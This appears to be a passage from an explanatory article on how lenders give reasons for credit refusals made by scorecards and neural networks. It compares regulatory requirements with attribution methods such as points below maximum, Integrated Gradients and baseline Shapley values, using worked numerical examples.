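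The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason. But *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, points out that under Regulation B the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to either.

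The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender that used a credit score in its decision to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The lender must still give its own reasons for the decision. If a bank refuses someone because of overdue debts in a credit report, it must give the overdue debts as a reason.

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB published circulars confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies when creditors use complex algorithms, but it withdrew them in 2025. In April 2026, it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*). Under that test, a practice could count as discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even without intent. The change took effect on July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). Neither the withdrawal nor the removal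 changed the duty to give reasons or the ban on intentional discrimination.

An attribution can correctly identify rental history as the main reason for a refusal without showing whether the network uses it as a proxy for race. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

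States can require more. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used and how, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough. If a company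 objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority must weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Neither European text prescribes an attribution method.

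### Points lost on a scorecard

Lenders produced reasons for credit decisions long before they used neural networks. A logistic regression scorecard adds up points for each feature, and the standard method for producing reasons, "points below maximum", ranks features by how many points the applicant failed to earn. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) explains that the lender calculates these missing points by multiplying the feature's regression coefficient by the difference between its best possible value and the applicant's value.

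Suppose a scorecard starts at 200 points, deducts 25 for each missed payment and 5 for each inquiry, and adds 2 for each year of credit history up to 30. The pass mark is 195. An applicant with one missed payment, four inquiries and eight years of history gets 171 points and is refused.

| Feature | Applicant | Best possible | Points lost against the best | Average just above the pass mark | Points lost against that average |
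|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 25 | 0.4 | 15 |
| Inquiries | 4 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Years of history | 8 | 30 | 44 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | | | 89 | | 27 |

The main reason is a short credit history when the applicant is compared with the best possible record. It is the missed payment when the comparison is with applicants who only just passed, which is the CFPB's first method, and the length of the history then hardly matters. The scorecard is linear and nobody disputes its coefficients, so the choice of comparison alone explains the difference.

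### The case for Integrated Gradients

A network has no single coefficient for each feature, so a lender can't apply points below maximum to it directly. In *Integrated Gradients is a Nonlinear Generalization of the Industry Standard Approach*, Boardman, Alam and colleagues (2022) argue that Integrated Gradients solves this problem and that the credit industry should adopt it as its standard.

The link is easy to see if the baseline is the best possible record, b. For feature i of a scorecard with coefficient βi, the two formulas are

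points lost = βi · (bi − xi)

IGi = (xi − bi) · (average gradient from b to x)

In a linear model the gradient is βi everywhere, so each feature's Integrated Gradients score is the number of points lost on that feature, with a minus sign. The applicant above gets −25 for missed payments, −20 for inquiries and −44 for the length of the credit history, for a total of −89.

When a feature's effect is not linear, Integrated Gradients replaces the coefficient with the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the applicant. Suppose a revised model gives 2 points per year of history for the first 20 years and nothing after that. An applicant with eight years then loses 24 points relative to someone with 30 years. The gradient at eight years is still 2, so multiplying it by the 22-year difference would give a loss of 44 points. Along the path from 30 years to eight, the gradient is 0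 for the first ten years and 2 for the other twelve, so Integrated Gradients correctly gives −24.

This shows that Integrated Gradients generalizes points lost, but not that it is the only method that does. DeepLIFT and baseline Shapley values reduce to the same numbers on a linear scorecard, and baseline Shapley values also give −24 in the revised model. The methods differ when features interact, and we can't use the old practice to choose between them then, because a scorecard without interactions has no joint effects to divide among features.

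The best possible record is also harder to define for a network. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate borrowers whose risk depends on utilization, the share of available credit in use. Risk is lowest at zero utilization for people with long credit histories, but at about 40% for people with very new credit files and no serious late payments. They built this interaction into the simulation, but a network could learn a similar one, and then no single utilization would be best for everyone.

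One solution is to constrain the network during training so that, for example, more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. Each constrained feature then has a best value at one end of its range. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* compares constrained and unconstrained networks using points below maximum, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and finds that the explanations differ by method.

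Using a perfect record as the baseline also goes against the usual advice to choose one with as little signal as possible. *Applications of Integrated Gradients in Credit Risk Modeling* (2022), also from Kennesaw State, argues that baselines with a strong signal can have useful interpretations of their own, and proposes two applications in the credit industry.

### The Wells Fargo case for baseline Shapley values

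Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo reached a different conclusion in the same year. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) compares a declined applicant with a reference record that the model would approve, and uses baseline Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds among the features. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model, and they consider it practical for up to about 20 features.

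They demonstrated it on 50,000 simulated credit card customers with ten features that imitate credit bureau data. They trained a network with three hidden layers and required its predicted risk to move in the expected direction for six of the features. The constraint did not reduce accuracy, as the constrained network had an AUC of 0.797 on test data, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained one.

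Several features measured nearly the same thing, such as inquiries in the last 12 months and credit card inquiries in the last 24. Nair and colleagues combined the ten features into five groups and switched each group as a whole. For two declined applicants, the scores were:

| Group | Applicant with a predicted default risk of 29% | Applicant with a predicted default risk of 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Balances | 0.13 | −0.33 |
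| Age of credit history | 1.93 | 1.79 |
| Utilization | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.48 |
| Inquiries | 1.17 | 0 |
| Total | 3.24 | 5.91 |

The first applicant's reasons would be the age of the credit history and the inquiries, and the second's would be late payments and the age of the credit history. Grouping features can change the scores of features outside the group. For example, the second applicant's score for the age of the credit history was 1.57 before the other features were combined.

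The choice of reference is the weak point of the demonstration. The reference record had favourable values throughout and a default risk of only 1.6%, while the lender's cut-off was 25%. In log-odds, the first applicant was 0.22 above the cut-off but 3.24 above the reference, and the scores divide up the larger difference. More than nine tenths of it is the gap between a barely acceptable customer and an excellent one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the wording and purpose of the US rules favour a reference close to the cut-off. Nair and colleagues' method permits such a reference, and they discuss using the nearest point on the decision boundary.

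Even among applicants who only just pass, the choice of comparison group can determine the main reason given for a decline. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a declined applicant in their simulation who had a recent serious delinquency and a utilization of 53%. They used boosted trees and averaged baseline Shapley values over 50 passing applicants. When they drew the 50 at random from applicants just below the risk cut-off, delinquency was the main reason. When they chose passing applicants who more closely resembled the declined one, the group had delinquency histories similar to that applicant's and an average utilization of 27%, and revolving credit became the main reason. They point out that the comparison may be inappropriate even if the scores add up exactly.

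The credit limit, balance and utilization are treated as one group because changing only one of them would create an impossible record. The lender still has to decide which of the three to name as a reason. A high score for the group could come from a high balance or a low limit, and an applicant would respond differently to each.

Feng and colleagues preferred baseline Shapley values to Integrated Gradients partly because Shapley values also work for tree models. But Nair and colleagues, from the same bank, have doubts about explaining tree models at all. A tree's output jumps at its thresholds, so two nearly identical applicants can get different decisions, and Nair and colleagues see no way to justify this to the applicant who was refused. If a lender accepts this objection and uses a smooth network, the main practical argument against Integrated Gradients no longer applies.

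A better argument for Shapley values in this setting is demand monotonicity, which Integrated Gradients lacks. Without that property, a factor can drop off the list of reasons in a notice because the applicant got worse on it, and a lender would find that hard to defend.

### Reasons when several firms share the scoring

A bank's model often uses scores from other companies. "Your credit score" is a poor reason to give an applicant, who can't tell what lowered the score. Chen and colleagues simulated this situation with the HELOC data to test their method of passing attributions back between companies.

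They removed one feature that was already an external risk estimate and divided the other 22 among three models. Boosted trees computed a fraud score, a neural network computed a credit score, and a second set of boosted trees, representing the bank's model, combined both scores with the bank's own features. The bank's model had an AUC of 0.681. The bank then passed attributions back to the other two companies, as in the earlier credit bureau example. This requires all three to cooperate and use the same baselines.

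Chen and colleagues explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants against 100 baselines, both drawn at random. In an ablation test that masked the five features with the largest positive or negative scores, DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods, KernelSHAP and IME, which estimate Shapley values by sampling. DeepSHAP was several orders of magnitude faster than either, and about ten times faster than LIME, which did much worse in the test. The other methods need access to all three models, which competing companies would be unlikely to share.

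The fraud and credit scores looked extremely important when the attributions covered only the bank's model. Tracing the scores back to their inputs showed that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last late payment. A bank could cite either of these in a notice.

In one of these findings, the credit model associated a *low* number of months since the last late payment with good risk, the opposite of what one would expect. A likely cause is the code −7 for no recent late payment, which is treated as a very low number unless someone recodes it. A notice would still be allowed to list "time since last late payment", because it doesn't have to give the direction, but an applicant who asked what the reason meant would get a baffling answer.

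Chen and colleagues are cautious about using DeepSHAP for credit decisions. Because it does not guarantee properties such as implementation invariance, they consider it better suited to debugging models and finding leads for further research. When the stakes are high, they suggest that it may be better to use a method that fully satisfies the axioms or an interpretable model. They add that both may be infeasible when several companies keep their models private, and in that case they consider DeepSHAP promising.

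### A reason is not advice

The feature with the largest score is not necessarily the one whose change would reverse the decision. This is true even of the linear scorecard, where the refused applicant needed 24 more points. Measured against the best possible record, the short history was the main reason for the refusal, but the applicant would need 12 more years of history to gain 24 points. Removing all four inquiries would gain only 20. Removing the missed payment would gain 25, which is enough by itself.

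Interactions widen the gap. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley score | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
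| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. If the applicant is 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting either listed factor alone would not reverse the refusal, but correcting utilization, which the notice omits, would. The applicant would have no reason to check the utilization figure, even if the credit report had it wrong.

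Switching methods does not help here. Suppose a network computes the joint effect as 4 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), where each feature is 1 when the problem is present and 0 otherwise. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT also give 2 to each factor.

A lender also can't just rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, neither would be listed for an applicant who has both, because correcting one would leave the penalty in place. The fraud detector's redundant warning signs raise the same problem. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the US rules support a reference near the cut-off but do not settle how to treat interactions.

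The two purposes of the notice require different information. The notice has to show what the score was based on to discourage discrimination, and an attribution is a reasonable summary of that. To help applicants improve or correct their records, it should identify changes that would affect the decision, which the lender can find only by changing the features and running the model again. The Court of Justice's suggestion in the Austrian case also concerns this second kind of information. I think a lender should compute the attributions and the useful changes separately, and not present the reasons for a decision as a plan for getting approved.

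A reason is also different from evidence that a factor predicts default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this evidence by comparing the odds of default with and without knowledge of a feature, given the rest of the record. If knowing an applicant's utilization raises the estimated risk from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. If two columns record the same delinquency, neither adds evidence once the other is known, but a model may use both, and both may get large scores. US rules require lenders to state the factor the model actually used, whether or not it carries new information about risk.

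### Validation, interpretable models and actual use

A lender could ask a vendor to show that its reasons are accurate, but the result depends on the test. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness can give opposite rankings of the same two explanations. One checks whether the scores predict how the output changes, another whether the selected features are enough to support the prediction, and the third whether the prediction falls without them. FinRegLab, a US research organization, used still other criteria to judge disclosed reasons in its 2023 evaluation of explanation tools for lenders, published with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess.

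Lenders can instead use a model that needs no separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that lenders and others making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models by default. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* summarizes the concern behind this argument as the risk that a complex model is right but its explanation is wrong, because the explanation only approximates the model. According to the book, practitioners reply that more accurate models reduce losses and that regulators accept explanations computed afterwards if someone has validated them.

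The accuracy gained from a more complex model varies. In the Capital One study, the network did no better than logistic regression. On small-business loans, Wang, Lesner and colleagues at the software company Intuit found that boosted trees beat a traditional scorecard by 7% on the K-S statistic, which measures how well scores separate good borrowers from bad ones (*Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, 2020). They constrained the trees so that predicted risk could only rise or only fall as a feature increased.

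A compromise between a scorecard and an unrestricted deep network is a network that computes a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. It can fit curved relationships that a scorecard can't. Because it has no interactions between features to divide up, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values all give the same scores for a given baseline. The lender still has to choose that baseline, as it does with a scorecard.

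Points below maximum is the only one of these methods that the sources describe as established practice in lending. Wells Fargo has filed a patent application for Nair and colleagues' procedure, which shows commercial interest but not that the bank uses it. Boardman and colleagues make a recommendation to the industry, and the fraud and credit companies in Chen and colleagues' work are simulated. Merrill and colleagues present Generalized Integrated Gradients as a method but don't document its use in lending decisions. Ponomareva and Caenazzo, in *Interpretability of neural networks*, show that a network for credit card defaults can be explained. None of these works documents a lender that sends applicants reasons computed with DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients.
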